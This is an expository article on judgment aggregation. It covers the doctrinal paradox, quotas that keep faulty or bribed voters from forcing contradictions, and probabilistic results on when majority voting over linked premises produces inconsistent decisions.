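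Under majority voting, a single judge decides an issue exactly when the other judges are tied on it (Bredereck and Luo 2024, *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas*). In their example, an investor asks three experts about a new company. The first two experts agree that it has strong competitors and would be highly profitable, but disagree about its marketability and its potential to become a cult brand. The third expert therefore decides the two disputed issues and has no influence on the other two.

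A similar bound applies to rankings. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (2018) studies computer networks where some nodes may behave arbitrarily, and uses the fact that *t* such nodes can shift each comparison between two alternatives by at most *t* votes.

Faulty voters may be able to change the result on an issue but unable to create a contradiction. Suppose 96 voters agree that there was no breach and no liability, but reject the contract by only 49 to 47. Five faulty voters can reverse the result on the contract, but both possible decisions, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), are consistent.

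To cause a contradiction, *b* faulty voters have to make every answer in some minimal inconsistent set win. If nobody screens their ballots, they do best by all voting for every answer in the set. They fail if the other voters reject at least one of those answers by more than *b* votes. A group is therefore safe from *b* faulty voters exactly when every minimal inconsistent set contains such an answer. In the example with 96 voters, that answer is "breach" in the set {P, Q, not R} and "liable" in the other two sets.

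### When a group cannot screen its ballots

The margin test depends on how the other voters vote. A group may want a guarantee that holds for every combination of their ballots, and it may have good reasons not to screen. Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, accept ballots that violate the constraint, because voters may not know the constraint when they vote or may find it too much work to apply. They give the example of friends planning a trip around the world with one stop on each continent. Fares and connections change daily, so when the friends choose their favourite cities, they cannot know which combinations they will be able to afford.

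Endriss describes a council that can fund at most two of three projects: a school refurbishment, a summer festival and a car park. The five councillors judge each project on its merits and ignore the budget. Two cast (1,1,0), and the others cast (0,0,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). Each project wins a majority, so the council approves all three and exceeds its budget. Only one councillor voted for all three, and that ballot isn't faulty, because nobody had asked them to stay within the budget.

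Other fields also work with unrestricted ballots. Endriss notes that research on belief merging, which combines several sources of information into one body of beliefs, usually requires only that each source obey ordinary logic. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) considers both voters who submit proper rankings and "irrational" voters, who may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

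A group that accepts such ballots can choose a consistent decision as a whole instead of voting issue by issue, or it can keep issue-by-issue voting and raise the quota. When all ballots are consistent, a quota of (*k* − 1)/*k* is enough, where *k* is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. If a share *f* of the ballots is unrestricted, the group needs a quota of

(*k* − 1 + *f*)/*k*.

This formula does not seem to have appeared in print, but it follows from a short count. Take a minimal inconsistent set of size *k*. A consistent ballot supports at most *k* − 1 of its answers, while an unrestricted ballot may support all *k*. Average support per voter is therefore at most

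(1 − *f*)(*k* − 1) + *fk* = *k* − 1 + *f*.

If the group accepted all *k* answers, each would have more than (*k* − 1 + *f*)/*k* of the votes. Together they would have more than *k* − 1 + *f* votes per voter, which is impossible. Smaller minimal inconsistent sets need a lower quota, so this quota works for them too.

For the contract rule, *k* is 3. If up to a tenth of the ballots are unrestricted, the quota is 2.1/3, or 0.70. In a group of 30 with three faulty voters, an answer must win more than 21 votes. A threshold of 21 would fail if the 27 consistent voters split equally among (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) and the faulty voters all cast (1,1,0). "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" would then each have 21 votes, 18 from consistent voters and three from faulty ones. A threshold of 22 excludes all three answers. A similar equal split shows that no lower quota is enough for any other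 *k*, provided the consistent voters divide evenly into *k* groups.

The higher quota also makes it harder for the faulty voters to get their own answer accepted. Even if all of them support it, it needs votes from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the consistent voters. In the group of 30, an answer with 22 votes has at least 19 from the 27 consistent voters, which is more than two thirds. In effect, the new quota applies the old one to the consistent voters alone, although the group doesn't know who they are.

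In *Guaranteeing Feasible Outcomes in Judgment Aggregation*, Colley (2019) addresses the closely related question of which quotas guarantee an acceptable decision when ballots and decisions must satisfy different constraints. But Colley holds every voter to the same constraint, whereas in the count above, a minority is exempt from it.

Raising the quota has a cost, because the faulty voters can use it to block decisions. If they all oppose an answer, it can win at most a share 1 − *f* of the vote, even when everyone else supports it. Once *f* reaches 1/(*k* + 1), that is no longer enough to exceed the quota, and the faulty voters can leave every issue undecided:

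| Size of the largest minimal inconsistent set | Quota with no faulty ballots | Quota with 10% faulty ballots | Faulty share that can block every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 77.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 9.1% |

With nine premises and a conclusion, as in the last row, a tenth of the voters can therefore stop the group from deciding anything. Screening helps a little because it lets the group keep the original quota, under which the faulty voters need a share of 1/*k* to block every answer. For the contract rule, that share is a third instead of a quarter.

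The group also has to estimate *f* before it votes. If the true share of faulty ballots is higher than the estimate, the guarantee of consistency no longer holds.

### Bribery and control

So far the faulty voters have been a fixed set of people, but an outside attacker may be able to choose them. In *bribery*, the attacker dictates the ballots of a limited number of voters. In *control*, the attacker changes the structure of the vote, for example by adding or removing issues.

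When the set of faulty voters is fixed, those who want a particular result from issue-by-issue majority can simply vote for it. A briber has a harder task, which is to choose whom to bribe. Bribing a voter helps only on the issues where that person would otherwise have voted against the briber's position, so the briber needs a small set of people who together make up the shortfall on every issue.

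In *On Complexity of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda*, Christian, Fellows and colleagues studied this problem for issues with no logical links. Their lobby knows how everyone intends to vote, wants a particular result on each issue, and can rewrite *k* ballots. As in the margin test, the attack is impossible if the lobby is more than *k* votes short on any issue. Otherwise the problem is "W[2]-complete", which they took as strong evidence that it is intractable even for small *k*. The best general method they knew for such problems was to try every group of *k* voters. They concluded that lobbying under direct democracy is "virtually impossible".

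In *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014) give a simple greedy method that always finds the smallest possible bribe when there are at most four issues. They also solved the problem efficiently for more issues in experiments with random and real voting data.

One of their examples uses the recorded votes of five faction leaders in the German parliament. A lobby wants the group to recognise access to water as a human right, ban a nationalist party, and refuse financial help to Ireland and to Cyprus. It already has a majority for the ban, but it lacks one vote on water and two on each aid question, so it has to bribe at least two leaders. Two are enough, because two leaders oppose the lobby on all four issues.

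Screening ballots for consistency would not prevent such an attack on linked issues if the lobby wanted a consistent outcome. The lobby could tell each bribed voter to submit that outcome as their ballot, and all of these ballots would pass.

In *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues extended the study of such attacks to logically linked questions. They considered premise-based rules, under which the group votes on the premises and infers the conclusions. Most of the attacks they studied are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. However, Bredereck and Luo point out that the proofs usually rely on long or complicated formulas, while real groups often use simple ones.

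For simple formulas, they find it easy to check whether one faulty ballot could change a result. The investor in their example infers that the company is a short-term risk if it lacks marketability or high profitability. The first two experts have already settled that it would be highly profitable, so the conclusion depends on marketability, which the third expert decides. The same check works for any conclusion that joins premises or their negations with "or". If the premises that the other voters have settled already make the conclusion true, the faulty voter cannot change it. Otherwise, the faulty voter can change the conclusion exactly when it contains a premise which that voter decides.

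Bredereck and Luo show that planning bribery remains NP-hard even when every conclusion has the form "P or Q". For these conclusions, the problem becomes tractable if the number of voters the briber can afford is fixed in advance, as it is for most real bribers.

The problem is harder still under the Kemeny rule, which picks the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the ballots. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (de Haan, 2016) shows that bribery and control by adding or removing issues are both Σ₂ᵖ-complete under this rule. Even checking whether a proposed attack works then requires solving an NP-complete problem. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and colleagues) proves that bribery is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete under four more rules that always return consistent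 decisions. In its model, only certain voters can be bribed, and the problem is just as hard when the briber cares about a single answer.

These results offer groups limited protection because they concern the worst case. De Haan warns that attacks may be easy to find in restricted settings, and Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, also caution against treating theoretical hardness as practical security. Conati and colleagues have built an open-source program that searches for successful attacks under all five rules, and it solved some of the problems they constructed from standard election datasets. A large lead is better protection than computational hardness, because a briber with too few votes to overturn it will fail with any amount of computing power.

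## How independent mistakes produce inconsistent decisions

The limits on faulty voters describe the worst that a hostile minority could do. Error-prone voters don't coordinate, and their mistakes partly cancel out. This helps the group on a single yes/no question. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the probability of a correct majority rises towards 1 as the group grows. But when questions are linked, the same cancelling out can make a contradiction almost certain.

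### Ballots drawn at random

List's model treats each ballot as an independent random draw. Every voter casts (1,1,1) with probability α, (1,0,0) with probability β, (0,1,0) with probability γ and (0,0,0) with probability δ. These probabilities add up to 1 and are the same for everyone. The number of voters is odd, so no vote ends in a tie.

With three voters, the majority decisions are inconsistent only if each voter casts a different one of the three ballots from the contract case. The probability that the first voter casts (1,1,1), the second (1,0,0) and the third (0,1,0) is αβγ. The three ballots can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so the probability of an inconsistency is 6αβγ. If all four ballots are equally likely, this is 6/64, or about 0.094. Its maximum is 2/9, when each of these three ballots has a probability of one third.

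For larger groups, we have to add up the probabilities of all the vote totals that lead to an inconsistency. The probability that exactly *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* voters cast the four ballots is

*n*!/(*a*! *b*! *c*! *d*!) × αᵃβᵇγᶜδᵈ.

Alabert and Farré (2018) point out in *The doctrinal paradox* that this formula holds whether or not the questions have correct answers. The only requirements are that voters are independent and share the same four probabilities.

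List calculated the probability of an inconsistency for eight distributions and for groups of up to 1,501 voters. These are six of his distributions:

| α, β, γ, δ | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.0938 | 0.2157 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.25 |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.0975 | 0.2365 | 0.3362 | 0.5426 | 1 |
| 0.24, 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.0972 | 0.2144 | 0.2375 | 0.1897 | 0 |
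| 0.49, 0.20, 0.20, 0.11 | 0.1176 | 0.3570 | 0.5798 | 0.7366 | 1 |
| 0.51, 0.20, 0.20, 0.09 | 0.1224 | 0.3432 | 0.4201 | 0.2634 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 0.2156 | 0.6188 | 0.9989 | 1.0000 | 1 |

The limits follow from the law of large numbers. In a small group, the share of voters who cast a given ballot can be far from its probability, but as the group grows the two come closer together. The group contradicts itself when more than half the voters accept P, more than half accept Q, and less than half accept both. List therefore proves that the probability of an inconsistency tends to 1 if

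α + β > 1/2, α + γ > 1/2, and α < 1/2.

If any of these inequalities is reversed, the probability tends to 0.

The rows that begin with 0.49 and 0.51 show how sharp this boundary is. In both, about 70% of voters can be expected to accept each premise. As the number of voters grows, a contradiction becomes certain if 49% accept both premises, because the conclusion fails, but disappears if 51% do, because the conclusion passes. With three voters, however, a contradiction is slightly more likely in the 0.51 row than in the 0.49 row.

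Convergence is slow when a vote is this close. With 101 voters, chance typically moves the share of votes for an answer by about five percentage points, which easily obscures the difference between 49% and 51%. Even with 1,501 voters, the probability of a contradiction in the 0.49 row is only 0.78. In the last row, where every margin is at least 16 points, it reaches 0.91 with 31 voters. List cites cases like the last row in reply to the objection that results about very large groups are irrelevant to courts and committees. The reply works when opinion clearly favors one side, but when the expected vote is nearly even, the limit is a poor guide to what a committee will do.

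The inequalities do not apply to the first row, because the expected support for each premise is exactly one half. When all four ballots are equally likely, the majority votes on P and Q are like two independent tosses of a fair coin, so both premises pass with probability 1/4. On average, only a quarter of the voters accept the conclusion, so in a large group it almost always fails. The decisions therefore contradict each other in about one case out of four. In small groups the conclusion sometimes passes along with the premises, so the figure for three voters is lower.

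Social choice theorists call the assumption of equally likely ballots an *impartial culture*. It's a convenient baseline, but moving even a tiny amount of probability from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) raises the limit from 0.25 to 1. Moving it the other way lowers the limit to 0.

The published version of List's study, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), also considers an *impartial anonymous culture*, in which every possible set of vote totals is equally likely. Three voters can produce 20 sets of totals, only one of which is inconsistent, so the probability of inconsistency is 0.05. As the group grows, this probability approaches 1/8, because both premises pass in a quarter of the cases and the conclusion fails in half of those. If we knew nothing about α, β, γ and δ and treated all their possible values as equally likely, the probability that a very large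 group would reach inconsistent decisions would also be about 1/8.

### Right about the premises, wrong about the conclusion

The probabilities so far could describe any kind of opinion. For error-prone voters, List derives them from each voter's probability of judging the premises correctly, *p* for P and *q* for Q. He assumes that both exceed one half, that all mistakes are independent, and that each voter draws the conclusion that follows from his or her own views of the premises.

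If both premises are true, a majority can be expected to accept each of them. But a voter will accept the conclusion only if they are right about both premises, which has probability *pq*. If *pq* is below one half, a large group will almost certainly accept both premises and reject the conclusion. If *pq* is above one half, it will almost certainly get all three answers right. At exactly one half, the group is about equally likely to accept or reject the conclusion, so the probability of a contradiction tends to 1/2.

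When competence is the same on both premises, the dividing line is the square root of one half, or about 0.71. List states his theorem for voters whose competence is below this value on both premises or above it on both. Multiplying the two competences also covers mixed cases. For example, voters with a competence of 0.9 on one premise and 0.55 on the other accept the conclusion with probability 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. Because this is below one half, the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

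If competence is 0.6 on both premises, the four ballots have these probabilities:

- (1,1,1): 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- (1,0,0): 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- (0,1,0): 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- (0,0,0): 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

With three judges, the majority decisions are inconsistent with probability 6 × 0.36 × 0.24 × 0.24, or 0.124. In a large group, about 60% accept each premise and about 64% reject the conclusion, so the probability of inconsistency tends to 1 as the group grows.

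For groups in between there is a convenient formula. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that a majority votes yes if each member does so with probability *x*. Both premises pass with probability *M*(*p*)*M*(*q*), since the votes on them are independent. From this we subtract *M*(*pq*), the probability that the conclusion passes as well. (Whenever it does, both premises must have passed.) The probability of a contradiction is therefore *M*(*p*)*M*(*q*) − *M*(*pq*), which gives the following values when both premises are true:

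| Competence on each premise | Probability of accepting R | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.124 | 0.402 | 0.957 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.130 | 0.377 | 0.580 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.098 | 0.143 | 0.002 | 0 |

More competent voters can therefore make a group less consistent. In a large group, voters who guess at random produce a contradiction a quarter of the time. If their competence rises to 0.6, they produce one almost every time, because the majority now reliably accepts each premise but most voters still get at least one wrong.

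Adding voters has a similar effect. With competence 0.6, a court of three accepts both premises with probability 0.42, and a court of 101 does so with probability 0.96. But the probability that the court also votes correctly on the conclusion, liability, falls from 0.30 to 0.002. It therefore matters whether the group votes on the conclusion at all.

A judge who is wrong about even one premise reaches the wrong verdict, as judges 2 and 3 did in the contract case. Most judges with a competence of 0.6 on each premise get at least one wrong.

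The result depends on the assumption that each judge's mistakes about the two premises are independent. If judges who were right about one premise were always right about the other, 60% of them would accept the conclusion, and a large court would be consistent and correct.

### When a premise is false

Large groups avoid this inconsistency when a premise is false. Suppose the contract was valid but the defendant did not breach it, so that (1,0,0) is correct. Each judge accepts Q only by mistake, with probability 1 − *q*, which is less than one half, so a large court will reject Q. A judge who accepts the conclusion must also have made this mistake, so fewer than half the judges can be expected to accept the conclusion. The court's decision is then (1,0,0), which is consistent and correct on every issue.

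This works for any competence above one half, because a voter can reject a false conclusion without getting both premises right. A voter reaches the wrong verdict only by judging the contract correctly but wrongly finding a breach. With a competence of 0.6, the probability of a correct vote on R is therefore 0.76, compared with 0.36 when both premises are true.

Voters' mistakes can still make a small group's decisions inconsistent. With three voters who each have a 0.6 probability of judging each premise correctly, the probability of an inconsistency is 0.083 if one premise is false and 0.055 if both are.

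How often a group contradicts itself therefore depends on how often all the premises are true. If each of two premises is true in half of all cases, independently of the other, both are true in a quarter of cases, and a very large court with competence 0.6 contradicts itself about a quarter of the time. These contradictions occur in nearly every suit the plaintiff deserves to win and almost never in the others. An impartial culture gives the same overall rate, but its contradictions are unrelated to the merits of the case.

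If the premises are linked by "or", the pattern reverses. List shows that contradictions become certain when both premises are false and *pq* is low, and disappear when at least one premise is true. In the clocking-in example, a large staff with moderate competence would be at risk of contradiction if the system neither raised productivity nor reassured anyone.

### More premises need more competent voters

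With *k* premises, a voter accepts a true conclusion only by getting all *k* right. If competence is the same on each premise and all the premises are true, contradictions disappear in the limit only when that competence exceeds the *k*-th root of one half:

| Number of premises | Competence needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Even if competence stays fixed, adding premises can make the group inconsistent. Voters who are right 90% of the time on each premise are right about all six premises of a case with probability 0.53, but about all seven with probability 0.48. A large group of such voters would therefore decide a six-premise case consistently and a seven-premise case inconsistently. With ten premises, only 35% of voters would accept a true conclusion.

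By contrast, under an impartial culture, where every combination of answers to the premises is equally likely, all *k* premises pass with probability 1/2ᵏ. The probability of a contradiction therefore tends to 1/8 for three premises and to less than 0.001 for ten. But a slight change in the probabilities can again overturn this result. List gives an example with three premises in which the probability of accepting all of them is 0.126 instead of 0.125, and the probability of rejecting all of them is 0.124. The probability of a contradiction then tends to 1.

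The threshold matters only if every premise is true, which may be rarer when there are many premises, so groups don't necessarily contradict themselves most often on long lists. If each of ten premises were true half the time, independently of the others, all ten would be true in only about one case in a thousand. Long lists are a greater risk where people bring cases only when they have good reason to think that all the premises are true.

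### Competence on every issue

A theorem in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) may seem to contradict all this. It concerns the *median rule*, which puts the voters' answers to each issue in order and takes the middle one. For yes/no issues and an odd number of voters, this is the same as issue-by-issue majority voting. The theorem assumes that voters are independent, that their judgments all follow the same probabilities, and that everyone is competent on every issue. Under these assumptions, the group never becomes less accurate on any issue as it grows, and its probability of being correct tends to 1. Since the correct answers satisfy the constraint, the probability of an inconsistency tends to 0.

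The two results agree once we count the conclusion, R, as an issue. The theorem applies only if voters answer R correctly with probability above one half, whatever the truth about P and Q. It doesn't apply to voters with competence 0.6 on the premises, because they get R right with probability only 0.36 when both premises are true.

For the contract rule, voters are competent on every issue when *p*, *q* and *pq* are all above one half. If R is false, voters with competence above one half on each premise already judge R correctly more often than not, so the condition on *pq* is needed only when both premises are true. The theorem begins to guarantee consistency at the same threshold at which List's contradictions disappear.

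The theorem also covers numerical questions, where competence does not require much precision. A voter must have a probability above one half of not underestimating the true value, and a probability above one half of not overestimating it. For example, economists might estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the first two. The median estimates can violate this equation even if each economist's own estimates satisfy it. As with the contract rule, the theorem requires competence on the total as well as on its two factors.

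Dietrich and List call their assumptions "very unrealistic". The assumption that voters are identical troubles them least, since the group still becomes almost infallible if its members are, on average, competent on each issue. Independence is harder to defend, because people who share evidence tend to share mistakes, and misleading evidence can push competence below one half.

Linked questions create a further difficulty even if the evidence is never misleading and the judges share no mistakes. We might reasonably expect careful judges to be competent on the premises, but that doesn't make them competent on the conclusion. The theorem's consistency result applies only to groups whose members would usually reach the right verdict on their own. That may be a fair description of a good court when a case has two or three premises, but it is much less plausible when a case has ten.

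### When voters have different opinions

Real voters' ballots don't all come from the same distribution, because some voters are better informed and some lean towards the plaintiff or the defendant. Liu and Xia (2022), in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, allow for these differences with *smoothed analysis*, which they also call semi-random analysis. Computer scientists use this method to study problems whose worst cases may not be typical.

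The analysis begins with a fixed set of possible distributions over ballots. An imaginary adversary assigns one of them to each voter, so the voters' underlying opinions can be as different or as similar as the adversary likes. Each voter then draws a ballot from their assigned distribution, independently of the others. Liu and Xia calculate how the probability of an inconsistency changes with the size of the group, both when the adversary tries to maximize that probability and when the adversary tries to minimize it.

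They prove that in either case only four kinds of behaviour are possible. The theorem applies to any number of premises, any logical rule that determines the conclusion from them, and any choice of quotas. It requires every distribution to give each ballot at least some minimum probability. For an adversary who wants contradictions, the four possibilities are:

| Probability of an inconsistency | Condition | Example |
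|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | No combination of *n* ballots gives an inconsistent result | A single voter |
| Falls exponentially with *n* | The expected vote shares give a consistent result for every mixture of distributions | Both premises true; competence between 0.75 and 0.9 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/√*n* | The conclusion only repeats or denies one premise, with a matching quota | R is the same question as P, but ties count as yes on P and no on R |
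| Does not vanish | All other cases | Both premises true; competence between 0.55 and 0.65 |

A group belongs to the first row whose condition it meets. The table is the same for an adversary who wants consistency, except in the exponential case, where a single suitable mixture of distributions is enough.

The rates differ because they depend on whether chance can easily move the vote totals to an inconsistent result. In a group of *n*, the actual totals usually lie within about √*n* votes of the expected ones. If no totals within that range are inconsistent, an inconsistency requires a very unlikely deviation, and its probability falls exponentially as the group grows. If inconsistent totals fill a substantial part of that range, the probability stays above some fixed positive value however large the group becomes.

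The 1/√*n* case occurs only because of ties. Suppose 100 voters answer the same question twice, once as a premise and once as a conclusion, and each is equally likely to say yes or no. The two results can differ only if the vote is tied 50 to 50 and the group breaks the tie differently each time. The probability of a tie is about 0.08, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

If the expected share of the vote lies exactly at the quota, either answer could win, so the condition in the second row must hold for both answers. This settles a case that List's convergence theorem left open, the impartial culture, in which all ballots are equally likely. P and Q are then evenly balanced and R is expected to fail, so the possible results are (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0). Since the last is inconsistent, the probability of a contradiction does not vanish as the number of voters grows.

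Liu and Xia illustrate their conditions with two kinds of voters. The first casts each of the four possible ballots with probability 0.25. The second casts (0,0,0) with probability 0.04 and each of the other three with probability 0.32. No mixture of these voters makes contradictions disappear, even if an adversary chooses it to make the group consistent. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a contradiction tends to 1/4 if all are of the first kind and to 1 if all are of the second.

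In other cases the outcome depends on the adversary's aim. Suppose both premises are true and each voter's competence may lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a contradiction tends to 1 if the adversary seeks one and gives everyone a competence of 0.6, but it falls exponentially if the adversary seeks consistency and gives everyone a competence of 0.8.

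When voters differ in competence, their average chance of accepting both premises matters more than their average competence. Suppose half the voters have competence 0.55 on each premise and half have 0.85. Their average competence is 0.70, slightly below the threshold of 0.71 for identical voters. But voters in the two halves accept a true conclusion with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.72, which average 0.51. This group becomes consistent as it grows, while a group whose voters all have competence 0.70 becomes inconsistent. The uneven group does better because the same people tend to be right about both premises.

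Simulations by Liu and Xia on artificial data agreed with the theorem. The theorem's main weakness is that it gives only rates, so a probability that settles at 0.001 and one that settles at 1 both count as "does not vanish". For identical voters, List's results are more informative because they usually give the limit itself. Like List's model, the theorem also assumes that the noise in individual ballots is independent.

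### Cycles are less likely

Rankings raise the same questions. If three voters each choose one of the six rankings of A, B and C at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, a probability of 0.056, compared with 0.094 for the contract rule. In large groups, the probabilities rise to about 0.088 for cycles and to 0.25 for the contract rule.

The difference is larger once the ballots are no longer equally likely. For the contract rule, a small shift towards (1,1,1) at the expense of (0,0,0) makes a contradiction certain. No equally simple shift has this effect on rankings. A cycle arises from the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. List shows that a cycle becomes certain in the limit only if all three are more common than their reverses (C > B > A for the first), or all three are less common. Each of the three differences must also be smaller than the other two combined.

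This is because each ranking supports two of the three links in the cycle and opposes the third. For example, A's lead over B is the difference for A > B > C plus the difference for C > A > B, minus the difference for B > C > A. If one difference is larger than the other two combined, it breaks the link it opposes.

List also suggests comparing the share of all possible distributions that leads to each paradox. This share is one eighth for the contract rule, as in an impartial anonymous culture, and one sixteenth for three alternatives. He warns that such figures are hard to interpret, since there is no reason to suppose that real opinions are spread evenly over all possible distributions.

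His strongest argument concerns voters who are only slightly competent. Suppose A is the best of three alternatives, and each voter ranks A first with probability 0.36 and each of the others first with probability 0.32. If voters choose their second preferences in the same proportions, each prefers A to B with probability 0.36/0.68, or about 0.53, and prefers A to C with the same probability. A large group will therefore prefer A to both, which makes a cycle impossible. But if voters in the contract case judge each premise correctly with probability 0.53 and both premises are true, only 28% accept the conclusion, and a large group will almost certainly accept both premises but reject the conclusion.

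In the ranking example, a slight tendency to recognise the best alternative makes voters competent on both comparisons that involve it, which is enough to rule out a cycle. But in the contract case, voters with a slight tendency to judge the premises correctly are still incompetent on the conclusion. The comparison favours rankings partly because it assumes that both premises are true. If at least one were false, the contradiction would disappear from large groups, as cycles do.

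Some linked questions rarely produce inconsistent decisions, even in small groups. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2012) studies experts who revise their opinions after learning what others think, as in a Delphi study, where a facilitator passes opinions between experts who never meet. Each expert's theory is a list of the situations he or she considers possible. With two yes/no issues there are four situations, and a theory is consistent if it allows at least one. Each expert decides whether to keep a situation by a majority vote among the experts whose theories are close enough to his or her own. An expert becomes inconsistent if these votes rule out all four situations.

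The experts begin with randomly chosen consistent theories. If three experts all take one another into account, 60 of the 3,375 possible combinations of theories (1.8%) lead to a contradiction. Wenmackers and colleagues found that an expert's probability of becoming inconsistent always stayed below 2%, and that adding experts or issues could make it as small as desired.

The law of large numbers explains this result as well. No expert starts by ruling out every situation, so each situation appears in 8 of the 15 possible theories, slightly more than half. If a large group of experts all listen to one another, they will therefore tend to keep every situation. Their theory is then consistent but uninformative, because it rules nothing out.

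There is little evidence from real votes. Liu and Xia point out that courts and similar bodies decide relatively few cases and often have to protect privacy, so researchers have few datasets. List cites a 1997 study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three environmental propositions on the California ballot in 1990. The electorate accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the voters in the sample had chosen that combination. If all eight combinations had been equally popular, each would have had 12.5%. If Californians had also voted on the winning combination as a package, they would presumably have rejected it, which would have been a real collective inconsistency. But they voted only on the three propositions, and no logical rule connected them.

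## Biased voters and shared errors

When voters err independently, their mistakes partly cancel out. Voters who share a bias tend to err towards the same answer, so their mistakes accumulate as more of them join the group.

Suppose a large electorate decides a contract case in which both premises are true. A share *b* of the voters distrust plaintiffs so much that they always vote no on everything (0,0,0). The other voters have competence 0.8 on each premise, err independently, and draw the conclusion that follows from their own answers. The expected share of yes votes is then 0.8(1 − *b*) on each premise and 0.64(1 − *b*) on the conclusion.

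The conclusion passes only if 0.64(1 − *b*) exceeds one half, so it fails once *b* is above 0.219. The premises have more votes to spare and fail only once *b* is above 0.375. This gives three possible outcomes:

| Share that always votes no | Decision | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.219 | (1,1,1), correct | 0 |
| 0.219 to 0.375 | (1,1,0), inconsistent | 1 |
| Above 0.375 | (0,0,0), consistent | 3 |

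At the lower boundary, the bloc does as much damage as the worst-case bounds allow for a faulty minority of its size, even though its members are not trying to cause a contradiction. Above the upper boundary, the bloc decides every question, and the contradiction disappears because the electorate is now wrong about the contract and the breach as well as about liability.

If the other voters have competence *p* on each premise, and *p* is above 0.71, majority votes are inconsistent when the biased bloc's share of the electorate is between 1 − 1/(2*p*²) and 1 − 1/(2*p*). For a competence of 0.9, this range is only 0.383 to 0.444. For a competence of 0.7, the votes are inconsistent even without a biased bloc and remain so until the bloc's share reaches 0.286. A larger bloc would remove the inconsistency by defeating both premises.

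These boundaries are sharp only in very large groups. If 30 of 101 voters always vote no and the others have competence 0.8, the probability of a contradiction is a little over 80%. In a court of three where one judge always votes no, a question passes only when both other judges accept it. If both premises pass, these two judges have accepted both premises, so the conclusion passes too and the court can never contradict itself. But if the two judges have competence 0.8, the court's probability of getting all three answers right is only 0.41, compared with 0.70 when all three judges have that competence.

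### A bloc that always votes yes

Now suppose that the contract was valid but the defendant did not breach it, and that the biased voters favour plaintiffs and always cast (1,1,1). The expected shares of yes votes are:

- P: 0.8 + 0.2*b*
- Q: 0.2 + 0.8*b*
- R: 0.16 + 0.84*b*

P always passes, Q passes once *b* exceeds 0.375, and R passes once *b* exceeds about 0.405. A bloc smaller than 0.375 leaves the decision at (1,0,0), which is correct. A bloc larger than about 0.405 produces (1,1,1), which is consistent but wrong about both breach and liability. The electorate contradicts itself only in the narrow range between these thresholds, where P and Q pass but R fails.

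The range is narrow because few voters accept Q but not R. To do so, a voter must wrongly find a breach and wrongly reject the contract, and such voters make up 0.04(1 − *b*) of the electorate. When both premises were true, 0.16(1 − *b*) of the electorate accepted a given premise but not the conclusion.

In the inconsistent range the electorate decides (1,1,0), so it is wrong about the breach but right that the defendant is not liable. More bias again removes the contradiction, because the electorate then gets liability wrong too. If the biased voters instead opposed the plaintiff in this case, they would add to the majority against Q, and a large electorate would be consistent whatever the size of the bloc.

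### Biases about different premises

So far the biased voters have all shared one bias. Suppose instead that half of them never find a valid contract and the other half never find a breach, and that both premises are true. Each biased voter judges the remaining premise with competence 0.8, like everyone else.

Only the unbiased voters can accept the conclusion, so it still fails once the total share of biased voters, *b*, exceeds 0.219. But each premise now loses the votes of only half the biased voters, so its expected vote share is 0.8(1 − *b*/2), which stays above one half until *b* reaches 0.75. When *b* is between 0.219 and 0.75, the majority therefore accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion.

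Greater competence can then make inconsistency more likely. If 60% of the voters are biased in this way, a majority always rejects the conclusion, however well the others judge. If everyone has competence *p* on the premises they judge without bias, the expected vote for each premise is 0.7*p*. When *p* is below 0.714, a large electorate rejects both premises, so its judgments are consistent but wrong. Above that, it accepts both premises and contradicts itself, even if *p* is 1. In smaller groups with the same proportions, greater competence always makes a contradiction more likely, because one occurs whenever both premises pass.

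### Moving the quota to correct a known bias

A group that knows how its voters are biased can compensate by changing the quota. In *A skewed jury theorem*, Berna Kilinc (2025) proposes replacing the median judgment with another quantile, such as the first quartile. For a yes/no question, choosing a quantile amounts to choosing a quota. If the group lists the noes before the yeses, the third quartile is yes when more than about a quarter of the voters say yes.

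Dietrich and List explain that in Kilinc's theorem, a voter's probabilities of not overestimating and not underestimating the true value need not both exceed one half, as long as they add up to more than 1. The quantile then has to match the direction and size of the bias.

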